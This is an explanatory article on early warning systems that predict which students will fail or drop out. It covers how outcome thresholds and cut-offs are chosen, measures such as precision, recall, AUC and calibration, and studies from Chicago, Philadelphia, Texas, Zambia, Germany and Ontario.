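# Predicting which students are at risk of failing, and the ethics of labelling them

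## What it means to flag a student as at risk

Many schools and universities now use their student records to predict which current students will fail a course, drop out or miss some other standard. The software and procedures for doing this are called early warning systems. They score each student or check each student against a few rules, mark some as "at risk" or "high risk", and prompt a teacher or adviser to act before the predicted outcome occurs. In universities, this is part of learning analytics, the wider field of collecting and analysing data about students to understand or improve their learning.

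### From past records to a flag

Maya, an invented student, is four weeks into a first-year statistics course. To decide whether to flag her as at risk, the university first collects the records of everyone who took the course in the past five years. For each of them, it notes what staff could have known by week four and how the course ended. Someone then has to decide which outcomes count as bad. Suppose the university chooses a final mark below 40%. This outcome threshold divides the past students into those who failed and those who did not.

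A statistical program next searches the week-four information for patterns that separate the two groups. It produces a model, in effect a formula that turns a student's early record into a probability of failure. The model's inputs are called early signals. *A survey on predicting at-risk students through learning analytics* (Li, Wong and Liu, 2024) reviewed 233 published studies, of which 159 used marks from quizzes, assignments and other assessments, 135 used facts such as age or family income, and 111 used records of online behaviour, such as clicks on course pages. *Selling Student Success* (Vasquez, Gándara and colleagues, 2026), a study of the companies that sell these systems, mentions models at some universities that also use ID-card scans from the gym and the library.

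Maya has decent school grades, a poor first quiz and one missed assignment. The model uses these to produce a risk score of 35%. The university has set a cut-off of 30% and flags everyone above it, so an amber mark appears beside her name on her adviser's weekly list. The adviser decides what to do next, and may phone her, offer her a tutor, or remember that she was ill in the week of the quiz and do nothing.

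Real systems work the same way with more data. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) describes a state system that uses more than 40 facts about each pupil and builds its models from the five most recent year groups with known results. Because graduation comes years after the prediction, the model for pupils in eighth grade (age 13 to 14) in 2020–21 used data on children who had been in eighth grade between 2011 and 2016. Every early warning system relies on some version of the assumption that new students will turn out much as earlier ones with similar records did.

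### Threshold, rule and cut-off

Maya's case involves two thresholds that people often confuse. The outcome threshold is the final mark below which a student fails (40%), and the cut-off is the risk score above which the university flags a student (30%). The university can move the cut-off at any time without changing the model, perhaps because its advisers have time for more phone calls. Raising the pass mark to 50% would change what the model predicts, so the university would have to build the model again.

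Many schools have no model or risk score. They flag any student who meets a rule based on a single signal, such as "failed one core course" or "attended 80% of the time or less". The terms can be confusing here, because failing a course can be either a signal or the outcome being predicted. At Maya's university, it is the outcome. In a school concerned about dropout, failing a maths course at age 12 is an early signal, and the outcome is leaving without a diploma six or seven years later.

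The phrase "at risk" hides all of this. An essay in The Conversation argues that anyone who must use the phrase should write "'This' places students at risk for 'that'", and that it is useless at best if "this" and "that" stay vague. An early warning system's outcome threshold defines "that" exactly. The system is much less helpful in identifying "this", because a signal can predict failure without causing it. For example, if Maya missed her assignment because she works nights, a reminder about deadlines will not help her much.

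### Measuring the predictions

Suppose the term is over and Maya's class had ten students. (Ten is far too few for a real test, but the arithmetic is the same.)

| Student | Risk score in week four | Flag at a 30% cut-off | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | yes | failed |
| B | 60% | yes | passed |
| C | 50% | yes | failed |
| Maya | 35% | yes | passed |
| E | 25% | no | passed |
| F | 20% | no | failed |
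| G | 15% | no | passed |
| H | 10% | no | passed |
| I | 4% | no | passed |
| J | 1% | no | passed |

Three of the ten failed, so the base rate of failure is 30%. The system flagged four students and two of them failed, which gives a precision of 50%: precision is the share of flagged students who do badly. Recall is the share of students who do badly that the system flagged, here two out of three, or 67%. Maya and B are false alarms, and F is a missed student. (Some papers count passing as the "positive" result and would call F a "false positive", so the plain names are safer.)

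Moving the cut-off raises either precision or recall and lowers the other. At 70% the system would flag only A, with 100% precision and 33% recall. At 10% it would flag seven students and catch all three failures, but precision would drop to 43%. Statistics cannot settle which cut-off is better, because that depends on how bad a needless phone call is compared with a failure nobody saw coming.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well the scores rank students, without using a cut-off. It is the share of pairs, each made up of one student who failed and one who passed, in which the student who failed had the higher score. There are 21 such pairs here. A outranks all seven students who passed, C outranks six and F outranks four, so the AUC is 17 out of 21, or 0.81. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

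Calibration is how closely scores match actual failure rates. Among students with a 30% score, for example, about 30% should fail. No two students in the table share a score, so calibration has to be checked on groups. The four flagged students have an average score of 56%, and half of them failed. The other six average 12.5%, and one in six failed. Both averages are close to the failure rates for such a small class. Halving every score would preserve the order, so the AUC would still be 0.81, but the scores would then imply one or two failures instead of three, and only A would remain above the 30% cut-off. A model can therefore rank students well even when its scores are poor estimates of their risk of failing.

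Another measure is accuracy, the share of all predictions that turn out right. In Maya's class it is 70%, the same as if the system had flagged nobody. Accuracy is still the most common measure in the research that Li and colleagues reviewed, appearing in 155 of the 233 studies, compared with 123 for recall, 107 for precision and 47 for AUC. No measure of calibration is among the ten most common. The rarer the bad outcome, the more accuracy can overstate how useful the predictions are. About 90% of Wisconsin's students graduate on time, so a prediction that every one of them will graduate would be about 90% accurate but would not help a school counsellor.

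### Chicago, Philadelphia and the "ABC" indicators

Early warning systems spread in the United States after public alarm in the early 2000s about how many young people were leaving school without a diploma. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 had also pushed schools to collect more data. In 2007, two studies found that schools could use a few ordinary records to identify many of the students who would not graduate.

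The Chicago study came from the UChicago Consortium, a research group that works on the city's public schools. It used a simple indicator for ninth grade, the first year of high school. Students were "on track" if they had enough credits to move up to tenth grade and no more than one semester F in a core course. Those who ended the year on track were almost four times as likely to graduate as those who did not. At the time, almost half of Chicago's high school students did not graduate. In the Consortium's press release, Elaine Allensworth, the study's lead author, called dropping out "a predictable event." The district mailed a summary to the homes of about 30,000 incoming ninth-graders and encouraged schools to follow the data through the year, so that teachers could step in before it ended.

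In Philadelphia the researchers started three grades earlier. Balfanz, Herzog and Mac Iver (2007), in *Preventing Student Disengagement and Keeping Students on the Graduation Path*, followed 12,972 sixth-graders for eight years and recorded who graduated from the city's schools on time or one year late. They then looked for rules that met two standards. About 75% or more of the students a rule flagged had to end up not graduating, and the rule had to catch about 10% or more of all the non-graduates. The paper's terms are "predictive power" and "yield", but these are precision and recall. Test scores from the end of fifth grade turned out to be poor predictors. Grades, attendance and behaviour did better:

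| Rule in sixth grade | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Attended 80% of the time or less | 83% | 23% |
| Failed English | 82% | 17% |
| Failed maths | 81% | 21% |
| Suspended out of school | 80% | 10% |
| Unsatisfactory behaviour mark in any subject | 71% | 50% |
| Any of the rules except suspension | 71% | 60% |

The behaviour rule missed the 75% standard, but the researchers kept it because it identified half of the non-graduates on its own. Partly because that rule is so broad, the combined rule in the last row flags 48% of all sixth-graders, which is a lot of children for any school to "target".

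In the whole year group, 57% of children did not graduate. The figure was 71% among flagged children and 44% among those without a flag. Balfanz and colleagues wrote that sixth-graders with these problems "do not recover", but 29% of the flagged children, more than 1,600, did graduate. The number of unflagged children who did not graduate is somewhat uncertain, because the study counted children who moved to other districts as non-graduates. About a fifth of the unflagged non-graduates had transferred or moved, and some of them may have finished school elsewhere.

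Counting a child's flags predicts graduation better than checking whether the child has any. The graduation rate was 56% with no flags, 36% with one, 21% with two, 13% with three and 7% with all four. The count is in effect a crude risk score, and a school could set a cut-off on it. Based on the study's figures, flagging only children with two or more would give a precision of 83% and a recall of 27%.

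This work led to the "ABC" indicators: attendance, behaviour and coursework. Much of their appeal is that schools already record all three, and a teacher can check them without a computer model.

The idea then moved to universities, where online course sites provided new data on students within weeks of the start of term. Purdue University's Course Signals, which showed students a red, yellow or green light, was one of the best-known examples. Research came later. Li and colleagues found no studies from before 2009, at most three a year until 2014, and 48 in each of 2022 and 2023. Most of the studies they found (176) predict marks or passing, while 62 predict dropout.

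### How common the systems are

In June 2025, 62% of American public schools reported using a screening tool that draws on student data to identify those at risk. This is the newest national figure, and it comes from the School Pulse Panel, a survey by the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES). *June 2025 School Pulse Panel results* (Education Research Report, 2025) reproduces the agency's findings. In its questionnaire, NCES (2025) gave early warning systems as one example of such a tool and did not ask whether the tool calculated a risk score, so a school that checks attendance and grades against fixed rules could fairly have answered yes. For schools that used the tool to spot poor attendance, NCES listed possible responses, including a notice to parents, an adult mentor and a place on a dropout prevention programme.

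In 2014–15, 52% of respondents to a US Department of Education survey said they had some version of an early warning system, according to Perdomo and colleagues. The 2025 figure is ten points higher, but this is weak evidence of growth because the 2025 question is so broad. NCES also classes the panel's results as experimental data.

Figures for universities are older and less precise. In a 2018 survey across three American higher-education associations, 89% of respondents said they used predictive analytics, a term that covers forecasting for many purposes besides spotting students in trouble. A narrower estimate for 2019 is that about a third of four-year institutions and 19% of public two-year colleges had contracts with for-profit companies for predictive analytics. Vasquez and colleagues still relied on both figures in July 2026, which suggests that nobody has published a better count.

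Interest in using AI to identify at-risk students seems high. In a survey by Ellucian, a company that sells software to colleges, executives ranked this among the most valuable uses of AI, behind cybersecurity and financial forecasting. The practice is not limited to the United States. In September, Bayoumi (2026) reported in the newspaper *Emarat Al Youm* that private schools in the United Arab Emirates had adopted "smart warning" programmes, which use AI to detect pupils falling behind and help staff plan support.

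### Being right and doing good

Perdomo and colleagues judge an early warning system by whether it ranks students correctly by risk and whether putting a student in a higher risk category improves that student's chances. Researchers can check the ranking by scoring past students on what staff knew early on, then comparing the scores with what happened. They cannot determine from past records alone whether the category helped, because the records don't show how the same student would have done without the flag.

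A system can correctly identify students at risk without helping all of them. *Most Schools Have Early-Warning Systems. Some Kids Are Still Getting Lost* (Sparks, 2024) describes a study of one large urban district by the Harvard researcher Yusuf Canbolat. The district's system correctly identified students missing more than 10% of school. Attendance then improved among those from high-income families but not among those from low-income families, whose absences more often had causes such as paid work, care for siblings or unstable housing. The system also flagged students missing between 4% and 10% of school, but their attendance did not improve.

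Success on the second test also makes the first harder to judge. Perdomo and colleagues say that high-risk predictions should be "self-negating prophecies", meaning that the flag should lead to help that prevents the predicted failure. Maya counted as a false alarm in the table because she passed. She may never have been in danger of failing, or she may have passed only because her adviser phoned in week five and found her a tutor. Her mark is the same either way, so only a comparison with similar students who weren't flagged could show how often such a call makes the difference.

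## How grade thresholds decide who counts as at risk

Before anyone built a model, Maya's university decided that a final mark below 40% was a bad outcome. If it had also counted withdrawal as a bad outcome, her adviser would have received a different list of names. Research papers often describe this choice in only a sentence or two, but it determines how many and which students can count as at risk.

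### Definitions in use

The most familiar threshold is the pass mark. Phiri, Chaibela and colleagues (2026), in *Which CS1 Students Will Fail?*, studied a compulsory first-year computing course at the University of Zambia, where the average failure rate was 39.7%. They labelled students as failing if their final exam score was below 45%, the university's minimum passing grade. But the exam is only half of the course mark, so a student with 44% on the exam and 70% on the coursework would be labelled as failing despite a course mark of 57%.

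Osborne and Lang (2023), in *Predictive Identification of At-Risk Students*, used letter grades from every course at an American university in one semester. They counted a student as at risk in a course if she ended it with a D, an F, a "not passing", an incomplete or a withdrawal. A withdrawal can mean that a student gave up, or that she changed her major early in the semester. Osborne and Lang also wanted to find students who might leave university altogether, and called a student "generally at risk" if the model predicted failure in more than one course. In one passage, however, they write "one or more", which would be a much larger group. They also mention an official sense of risk, in that American students can lose federal financial aid if their grade average, or the share of attempted courses they complete, falls too low.

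Failing several courses may be a different problem from failing one. In *Identifying When Support Matters Most*, Steadman followed 5,094 first-year students at a large public university in the American Midwest. In their first semester, 160 of them got two or more Ds or Fs, 321 got exactly one, and 4,613 got none. Half of the students with two or more continued past their first year, compared with 92% of those with none. Steadman suggests that a single failure may result from one difficult course, while several at once can bring academic probation, trouble with financial aid and fewer chances to recover.

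Some definitions of "at risk" include students who pass. On the German scale, 1.0 is the best grade, 4.0 the lowest pass and 5.0 a fail. In *Early Prediction of Student Performance Using Bayesian Updating with Informative Priors*, Schwerter, Krivošija and colleagues (2026) predicted results in a first-year maths course for business students and counted a grade of 3.3 or worse, roughly an American C−, as at risk. In the first of two year groups, 307 students took the exam, 78 failed and 158 counted as at risk. In the second, 323 took it, 80 failed and 166 counted as at risk. Just over half of the "at risk" students in each group therefore passed. Schwerter and colleagues reason that students who barely pass could also benefit from help. They add that this threshold splits the class into two nearly equal groups, which is useful for training a model but unrelated to which students are in trouble.

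Schwerter and colleagues' count also leaves out many students whom a university might worry about. Fewer than half of the 636 participants enrolled in the first year group sat the exam on the first of its two dates. They acknowledge that students who put it off may be at higher risk.

The broadest definition here comes from a public college in Ontario. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses the college's administrative rule, under which students succeed if they finish their programme within the allowed time. Everyone else is a non-success, whether they ran out of money, disliked the programme, failed their courses or transferred elsewhere. This group can include students who are doing very well and about to transfer to a better university. McConvey and colleagues kept the rule because the college plans with it, but they criticise it for treating all these outcomes as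 one kind of individual risk.

Texas law defines which students are at risk of dropping out. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Glossary of Terms, 2023-24*, the definition includes students in grades 7 to 12 who averaged below 70 out of 100 in two or more core subjects (language arts, maths, science and social studies) during a semester of the current or previous school year. These grades alone are enough to flag a student, without a predictive model. The statute, as reproduced on the legal website FindLaw, also covers most students who have ever repeated a year.

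Some of these studies make it possible to work out what share of students falls on the wrong side of the line:

| Line | Students | Share at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Grade of 3.3 or worse | German maths course | 51% |
| Below 45% on the exam | Zambian computing course | 40% |
| Failing grade (5.0) | German maths course | 25% |
| At least one D or F | American first-years | 9% |
| Two or more Ds or Fs | American first-years | 3% |

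The German and American students each appear twice, with a different grade threshold each time. Changing the threshold doubles one at-risk group and triples the other, although the students' work stays the same.

Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed 15 data scientists, eight of them in education, about how they choose what to predict. They mostly made do with the data they had. One, working on a model for university admissions, suggested a college grade average above 3.0 as the outcome because other teams had used that threshold, but worried that it might not suit the purpose. Another used an AUC of 0.7 to decide whether a project should go ahead. Interviewees tended to be stricter about performance cutoffs like this than about whether an outcome measured the right thing, so they may choose an outcome partly because it is easy to predict.

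Guerdan and colleagues also gave most of the education specialists an exercise in predicting which high school pupils were "academically at-risk", meaning that they would not reach basic proficiency in core subjects. The data included four outcomes: dropping out, a final-year average of C− or lower, a suspension or expulsion, and course completion. None of these measures proficiency directly, and a pupil can easily do badly on one and well on the others.

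Without a written definition of "at risk", staff use their own. Ravhuhali, Mboweni and Nendauni (2026), in *Hidden Discourses and Implications of "At-Risk" and "Underprepared" Labels*, asked newly appointed teachers at a South African university who the "at-risk" and "underprepared" students were. They named students who skip class out of overconfidence, students with disabilities, students who fail tests, and third-year students who still have first-year modules to complete. One teacher did not believe there were any at-risk students. Only 15 of 50 teachers replied, so the survey cannot show how common each view is, but even this small group would have referred very different students for support.

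### One model, four lines

Suppose a university has 1,000 first-year students and counts them as at risk if they will finish with a failing average, as 12% do. Its model has a recall of 80%, so it flags 96 of the 120 students who fail. It also wrongly flags 20% of the students who pass, or 176 of 880. Of the 272 students flagged, 35% fail.

Now the university raises the line to include students who pass narrowly, so that 30% fall below it. The model flags 240 of these 300 students and 140 of the other 700, so 63% of the 380 flagged students fall below the line. The table adds two more lines, with shares close to those in Steadman's study and the German course.

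| Share below the line | Flagged | Correct flags | False alarms | Missed students | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 218 | 24 | 194 | 6 | 11% |
| 12% | 272 | 96 | 176 | 24 | 35% |
| 30% | 380 | 240 | 140 | 60 | 63% |
| 51% | 506 | 408 | 98 | 102 | 81% |

The model classifies 80% of students correctly in every row. Precision rises from 11% to 81% only because more students are below the threshold. A software company could therefore advertise a very precise system by choosing a broad definition of "at risk". All 24 students missed in the 12% row failed, while many of the 102 missed in the last row would only have got a disappointing grade.

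The example holds recall and the false alarm rate constant to isolate the effect of the base rate. In practice both would change with the threshold, because each threshold needs its own model. Students just above and just below a threshold are also the hardest to tell apart, so a threshold in the middle of the class, where many students' grades cluster, may lower recall and raise the false alarm rate.

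### Setting the cut-off

After choosing the grade threshold, the university still needs a cut-off for the risk score. School leaders may be unsure whether to act when a student's risk is 51% or 90%, according to *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023). Many models default to 50%. *Frequentist forecasting in regime-switching models with extended Hamilton filter* (2025), a statistics paper that models students' intention to drop out, treats this default as one option and advises users to weigh missing students who need help against helping students who don't.

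There is a simple way to do that. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, *M* the cost of a missed student and *p* a student's risk of failing. If the university flags her, there is a chance of 1 − *p* that she would have passed anyway, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. If it doesn't flag her, the expected cost is *p* × *M*. Flagging costs no more than doing nothing when

(1 − *p*) × *F* ≤ *p* × *M*, which is the same as *p* ≥ *F* / (*F* + *M*).

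If missing a student is four times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. If the two are equally bad, it is 50%. With 1 penalty point for each false alarm and 4 for each missed student, the 30% cut-off in Maya's class of ten scored 6 (two false alarms and one missed student). Flagging everyone with a risk of at least 20% would have scored 3, and lowering the cut-off to 15% would have scored 4.

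The rule can also be used to work out from a threshold how a university weighs the two errors. One that flags students at a predicted risk of 30% implicitly treats missing a student as about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. Schwerter and colleagues write that a false alarm is less of a problem than a missed student, yet they divide their students at a predicted risk of 50%, which fits the rule only if the two are equally bad.

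All this requires calibrated scores, and many models do not produce them. When failures are rare, developers often add artificial examples of failing students to the training data to balance the two groups. Steadman used a method like this, as did Phiri and colleagues. If 12% of students fail but half of the training examples do, a student with a real risk of 12% will get a score of about 50%. A default cut-off of 50% then flags students whose real risk is 12% or more, as if missing a student who will fail were about seven times as bad as a false alarm. McConvey and colleagues also balanced their data, but then recalibrated the scores on real records.

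A university can also base its cut-off on its resources, as Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*. If advisers have time for 150 students out of 1,000, the university flags the 150 with the highest risk scores. McConvey and colleagues consider flag rates of 8–25% realistic for typical advising staff, so even the 272 flags in the 12% row would be slightly too many.

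A budget keeps the workload steady, but it makes each student's flag depend on who else enrolled. Maya's 35% might put her among the top 150 in a strong year and leave her out in a weak one. Under the cost rule, the decision about her would be the same every year, but an adviser may not be free to phone her. It is worth working out both, because a budget cut-off alone doesn't show how many students deserve a call and won't get one. If the cost rule produces 272 names and there is time for 150, that number is 122. Liu and colleagues note that an organisation may achieve more by adding resources than by refining who receives them.

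*Cross-Course Generalizability of SRL-Aligned Predictive Models Using Digital Learning Traces* (2026) adjusts the cut-off in each new course to the share of its students who are at risk. This avoids flagging far too many students in an easy course, but while a course is still running, someone has to estimate that share before the results are in.

### What a sharp line does

A grade threshold separates students who barely differ. Under the Zambian rule, 44% on the exam is a failure and 45% is a pass, although one lucky guess could account for the difference. The training labels record only pass or fail, so a student with 44% gets the same label as one with 5%. Steadman objects to yes/no outcomes because they hide how severe a student's difficulties are, but his own top category still puts two Ds together with five Fs. Schwerter and colleagues also tried predicting exam points and the full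 range of grades, which lets a school set the threshold after the predictions are made.

Students can stay flagged after the problem that led to the flag has passed. In Texas, a pupil who did badly last autumn but recovered in spring still meets the legal definition of at risk this year. In the dropout-intention model, once a student's estimated probability of intending to leave passes 50%, it stays above 50%, so the number of flagged students can only grow during the term.

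The same work can earn a C from one teacher and a D from another, and a rule that counts Ds does not adjust for this. Osborne and Lang ran into a related problem with online grade books, which some teachers use much more than others. Their program recorded missing work only if at least 80% of the class had a grade that week, and otherwise carried the student's previous grade forward. So if a teacher had marked only 70% of the assignments, a student who handed in nothing would look no worse than before.

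Early grades often both predict the outcome and form part of it. Osborne and Lang use a student's course grade after week five to predict the final grade in the same course. If the first five weeks count for 30% of the final mark and a student has averaged 40% on them, she needs about 83% on the remaining work to finish with 70%. The forecast is then partly arithmetic that a teacher could do without a model. Phiri and colleagues avoid this overlap by using quizzes and a test to predict the result of the exam alone. The drawback, noted above, is that a student can "fail" with a respectable overall mark.

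A model can underestimate students' risk if it is trained on data that leave out the help earlier students received. Suppose that 100 former students each had a 50% risk of failing, and that tutoring cut it to 25%. If the university kept no record of the tutoring, a model trained on its data would give similar new students a score of 25%, which is below the 30% cut-off at Maya's university. No one would contact them, and without tutoring half of them would fail. McConvey and colleagues say that the Ontario college has run support programmes for years but could not supply records of who had received support. Models can also overstate risk. Liu and colleagues mention "zombie predictions", a term from criminal justice research for forecasts that are too high because they rely on data from before a reform.

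### Risk, need and ability to benefit

A student with a high risk score may not need help, or may not benefit from the help available. McConvey and colleagues illustrate the difference between risk and need with two composite students, based partly on fieldwork at the college. One is a 19-year-old, the first in her family to go to college, who is coping well but is flagged largely because of her postcode and source of funding. The other is an international student struggling with coursework in his third language. The model gives him a low risk score because earlier international students usually finished, so his adviser doesn't hear of him until he fails to register for the next term.

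Ability to benefit is a student's chance of a good outcome with help minus her chance without it. Liu and colleagues write this as E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | *X*], where *Y*(1) is the outcome with help, *Y*(0) the outcome without it, and *X* what the institution knows about the student. Ranking students by risk uses only *Y*(0). Estimating ability to benefit also requires evidence on *Y*(1), ideally from a randomised trial.

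The cost rule already depends on this gap. Suppose a phone call costs 1 unit, a failure costs 50, and calls prevent one in ten of the failures that would otherwise happen. Calling a student with risk *p* then saves 5*p* on average, so the call covers its cost once the risk reaches 0.2. (This matches the earlier cut-off, because not calling a student who is going to fail saves 1 unit but loses an expected 5, a net loss of 4.) If calls prevent only one failure in fifty, the average saving is just *p*, and a call is not worth making to anyone who has a chance of passing. The right cut-off therefore depends on how well the help works, however good the risk model is.

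The students at highest risk don't always gain the most from help, as they would if it prevented the same share of failures at every level of risk. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, analysed two trials with more than 53,000 community college students in New York. Randomly chosen students received extra texts and emails reminding them to renew their applications for federal financial aid. The reminders raised the share who applied by the June deadline from 37% to 43% in 2017 and from 38% to 50% in 2018. They had the largest effect on students with a middling chance of applying without them. Targeting the students least likely to apply worked very poorly, worse even than targeting those most likely to apply. Athey and colleagues estimate that the colleges could have kept about 75% of the 2017 gain by reminding only a well-chosen half of the students.

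This estimate comes from a model in which a reminder multiplies each student's odds of applying by the same amount. If it doubles them, a 10% chance becomes 18%, a 50% chance becomes 67% and a 90% chance becomes 95%, so students in the middle gain the most. But a text message is a small intervention, and a form is easier to complete than a statistics course, so intensive tutoring might well help the weakest students most.

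*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) finds that helping people at highest risk first tends to do better than choosing at random. Choosing the people who would benefit most does better still if researchers can estimate the benefit accurately, but real datasets are often too limited for that. Schools without a trial of their own may therefore have to rank students by risk. They may also prefer to help the worst-off first, even if the total gain is smaller. Liu and colleagues accept that this fits common ideas of fairness, and ask institutions to state such preferences openly so that people can debate them.

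### The case for a simple public threshold

With a rule like the one in Texas, parents can check a school report to see whether their child qualifies and, if the school has made a mistake, point to the grade that proves it. The threshold is the same in every district, and a teacher can apply it without buying software. Texas law also requires districts to document whether extra teaching narrows the gap between at-risk pupils and the rest, and a fixed definition makes this easier. By contrast, the research model that McConvey and colleagues built for the Ontario college has 46 inputs, and staff there could see little of how the commercial platform processed its data. Even professionals can resist a measure they don't understand. One of the data scientists in Guerdan's study abandoned a sophisticated measure of student engagement because colleagues distrusted it whenever it contradicted them.

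This simplicity has drawbacks. The Texan grade rule flags a pupil with 69 in two subjects but not one with 40 in maths and 70 in everything else. Teachers know the threshold and can round a 69 up. The rule doesn't rank pupils by priority, so it is little help to a school with 200 flagged pupils and 50 tutoring places. Because it uses a semester's average, it can also flag pupils too late to help them in the semester when they fell behind.

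Simple rules also involve value judgements. Liu and colleagues point out that organisations without a predictive model usually sort people by categories of eligibility. They cite a study of American housing vouchers in which these categories reflected several goals, some of which conflicted. The Texas threshold of 70 is easy to understand, but readers cannot tell from the rule why the state chose 70, or why it chose two subjects.

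People can challenge the Texan rule largely because it is public. A university could also publish the main choices behind a model: its outcome threshold, its cut-off and the costs the university considered. Maya could then dispute the 30%, even if she couldn't follow the formula that produced her 35%.

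## How well prior grades and early coursework predict failure

Maya's 35% comes from a one-line formula. Researchers test such a formula by building it from data on one group of past students and checking its predictions for another group whose results they also know. Published scores range from little better than guessing to almost perfect, but the almost perfect ones usually come from flawed tests.

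### From early marks to a risk score

Logistic regression is one of the simplest models in use. It multiplies each signal by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Suppose Maya's university uses her average school grade and her first quiz mark (both out of 100), plus the number of assignments she has missed, and that its past records produce this formula:

*z* = 2.7 − 0.04 × school grade − 0.03 × quiz mark + 0.7 × missed assignments

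Maya averaged 70 at school and scored 40 on the quiz. If she had missed no assignments, her total would be 2.7 − 2.8 − 1.2 = −1.3. This total is the natural logarithm of her odds of failing. Her odds are therefore *e* to the power of −1.3, or 0.27, which means 27 failures for every 100 passes among students like her. Her probability of failing is the odds divided by one plus the odds, which is 0.27 / 1.27, or 21%.

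But she did miss one assignment, which raises the total to −0.6, the odds to 0.55 and the risk to 35%, above the 30% cut-off. A missed assignment doubles any student's odds under this formula, but how much the risk rises depends on the student's starting risk. Someone with 90 at school and 90 on the quiz would go from 3% to 5%.

The program chooses the weights that make past students' results as probable as possible. If a trial set of weights gives a student an 80% risk of failing, she contributes 0.8 if she failed and 0.2 if she passed. The program multiplies the contributions of all past students and adjusts the weights until the product stops growing. The resulting weights don't show that missing assignments causes failure.

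### What each signal adds

Grades from earlier terms are available before a course starts, and it is hard to find a better predictor. In *Is Big Data Better?*, Bird, Castleman and colleagues predicted course results for 226,784 students at Virginia's 23 community colleges, counting a D, an F or a withdrawal as failure. They trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees (each a series of yes/no questions about the student), on four terms in 2019 and 2020, and tested them on spring 2021. For students who had been enrolled before, administrative records alone gave an AUC of 0.855. Using only the 41 of the 279 predictors in those records that covered the student's age and overall academic history gave 0.841. The other 238, which covered the particular course and the student's preparation for it, gave 0.778.

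For students in their first term, predictions from administrative records had an AUC of 0.728, which Bird and colleagues consider too low to use. These students had no earlier college grades, and the data did not include their school transcripts. Bird and colleagues expect that adding transcripts would help a lot, but they could not test this. The study therefore provides much better evidence on the value of earlier college grades than on the value of school grades.

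Phiri and colleagues combined the first marks in the Zambian computing course, from three quizzes and a test, into one score. The test counted for 55% and the quizzes for 10%, 15% and 20%. Logistic regression on this score alone had an AUC of 0.72 in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on most of the data and tests it on the rest. Adding gender, source of funding, a marker for the pandemic years and activity on the course site raised the AUC to 0.74. Also adding course load and survey answers about earlier computer experience lowered it to 0.71, although students and teachers had named both as important. One explanation Phiri and colleagues offer is that the early marks already reflect motivation and experience. Another is that 284 students are too few for a model with so many predictors.

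In the final test, the model with early marks, background data and course-site activity had an AUC of 0.80. It flagged 87% of the students who failed the exam, but also 41% of those who passed. In a class of 100 with 35 failures, it would flag 57 students, of whom 30 would fail and 27 would pass, and it would miss 5 who fail. Phiri and colleagues also report an accuracy of 75%, but at the study's overall failure rate, the 87% and 41% figures imply 69%, so the published numbers don't all match. Raising the cut-off from 50% to 65% reduced the share of failing students who were flagged to 81%, and increased the share of flagged students who failed from about 59% to 70%.

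Osborne and Lang's model had an AUC of 0.81, almost the same as that of Phiri and colleagues' model, so the two rank students about equally well. Osborne and Lang used 22,041 records from one semester, and their model's inputs were the course grade after week five and markers for missing work in weeks three, four and five. It flagged only 27% of the students who failed and 3% of those who passed. Out of 100 course enrolments with about 14 failures, it would flag six, including four of the failures. Phiri and colleagues' model flags far more students, partly because more students fail the Zambian course and partly because they rebalanced the training data, which raises risk scores.

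Missing work seems to have some predictive value beyond the current grade. In Osborne and Lang's logistic regression, missing work in weeks four and five was still statistically significant after controlling for the week-five grade, while missing work in week three was not. With so many records, though, even a small effect can be significant. They did not try to predict earlier than week five because too few teachers had entered grades before then. An institution that wants earlier warnings may get more from asking teachers to set and mark a small assignment in week two than from buying a better model.

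Colleges can record clicks and logins from the first day, but how much these improve predictions depends on what the college already knows about the student. Bird and colleagues measured activity during the first quarter of each course, such as time online and the share of work handed in on time. They compared each student with others in the same class and also included activity in the student's other courses.

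| Signals | Returning students | New students |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative records only | 0.855 | 0.728 |
| Course-site activity only | 0.779 | 0.775 |
| Both | 0.872 | 0.825 |

Adding data on online activity to students' records produced 15 more correct predictions per 1,000 returning students and 83 more per 1,000 new students. The raw activity data take up one to two terabytes per term, so a college with few new students might reasonably decide not to use them. Activity predicted results better in English composition (AUC 0.81) than in pre-calculus (0.70), where students clicked less and wrote fewer and shorter discussion posts. Most of the data come from pandemic terms with a lot of online teaching, and activity may be less predictive for students who are back in the classroom.

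Even the best of these models identified only 51% to 62% of the students who got a D or an F or withdrew, depending on the signals and the group. The full model for returning students caught 78% of withdrawals and 62% of Fs, but only 37% of Ds. This fits the earlier point that students near a threshold are the hardest to classify.

Use of a learning platform seems to be a weaker predictor for young children. *Large scale study of primary school student performance* (2025) reports AUCs from 0.6 to just over 0.7 for models that include it, with most of the improvement in the first three months.

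The best picture of how predictions improve week by week comes from Lê, Abel and Laforge (2026), in *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?*. They used a public dataset from the Open University, a British distance-learning university, with 32,593 records of students in 22 course runs. About 53% of the records ended in failure or withdrawal. For each of the first eight weeks, they deleted everything that happened later, trained ten types of model on 80% of the records and tested them on the other 20%. The best model at each point had these AUCs:

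| Day 7 | Day 14 | Day 21 | Day 28 | Day 42 | Day 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

The biggest single improvement came in the third week. On day 7 the most important signal was the total number of clicks, and by day 56 it was the average mark on assessments so far. Early clicks therefore partly stand in for marks that don't exist yet. Lê and colleagues point out that clicks can also mislead, because some students click very little and do well, while others click constantly because they are stuck.

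### Simple and complex models

Researchers often use more complicated methods than logistic regression. In the 233 studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, decision trees appear in 129, random forests in 102, neural networks in 100 and logistic regression in 75. A more complex model can learn, for example, that infrequent logins predict failure only for students with poor marks. Logistic regression can do this only if someone adds the combination of logins and marks by hand.

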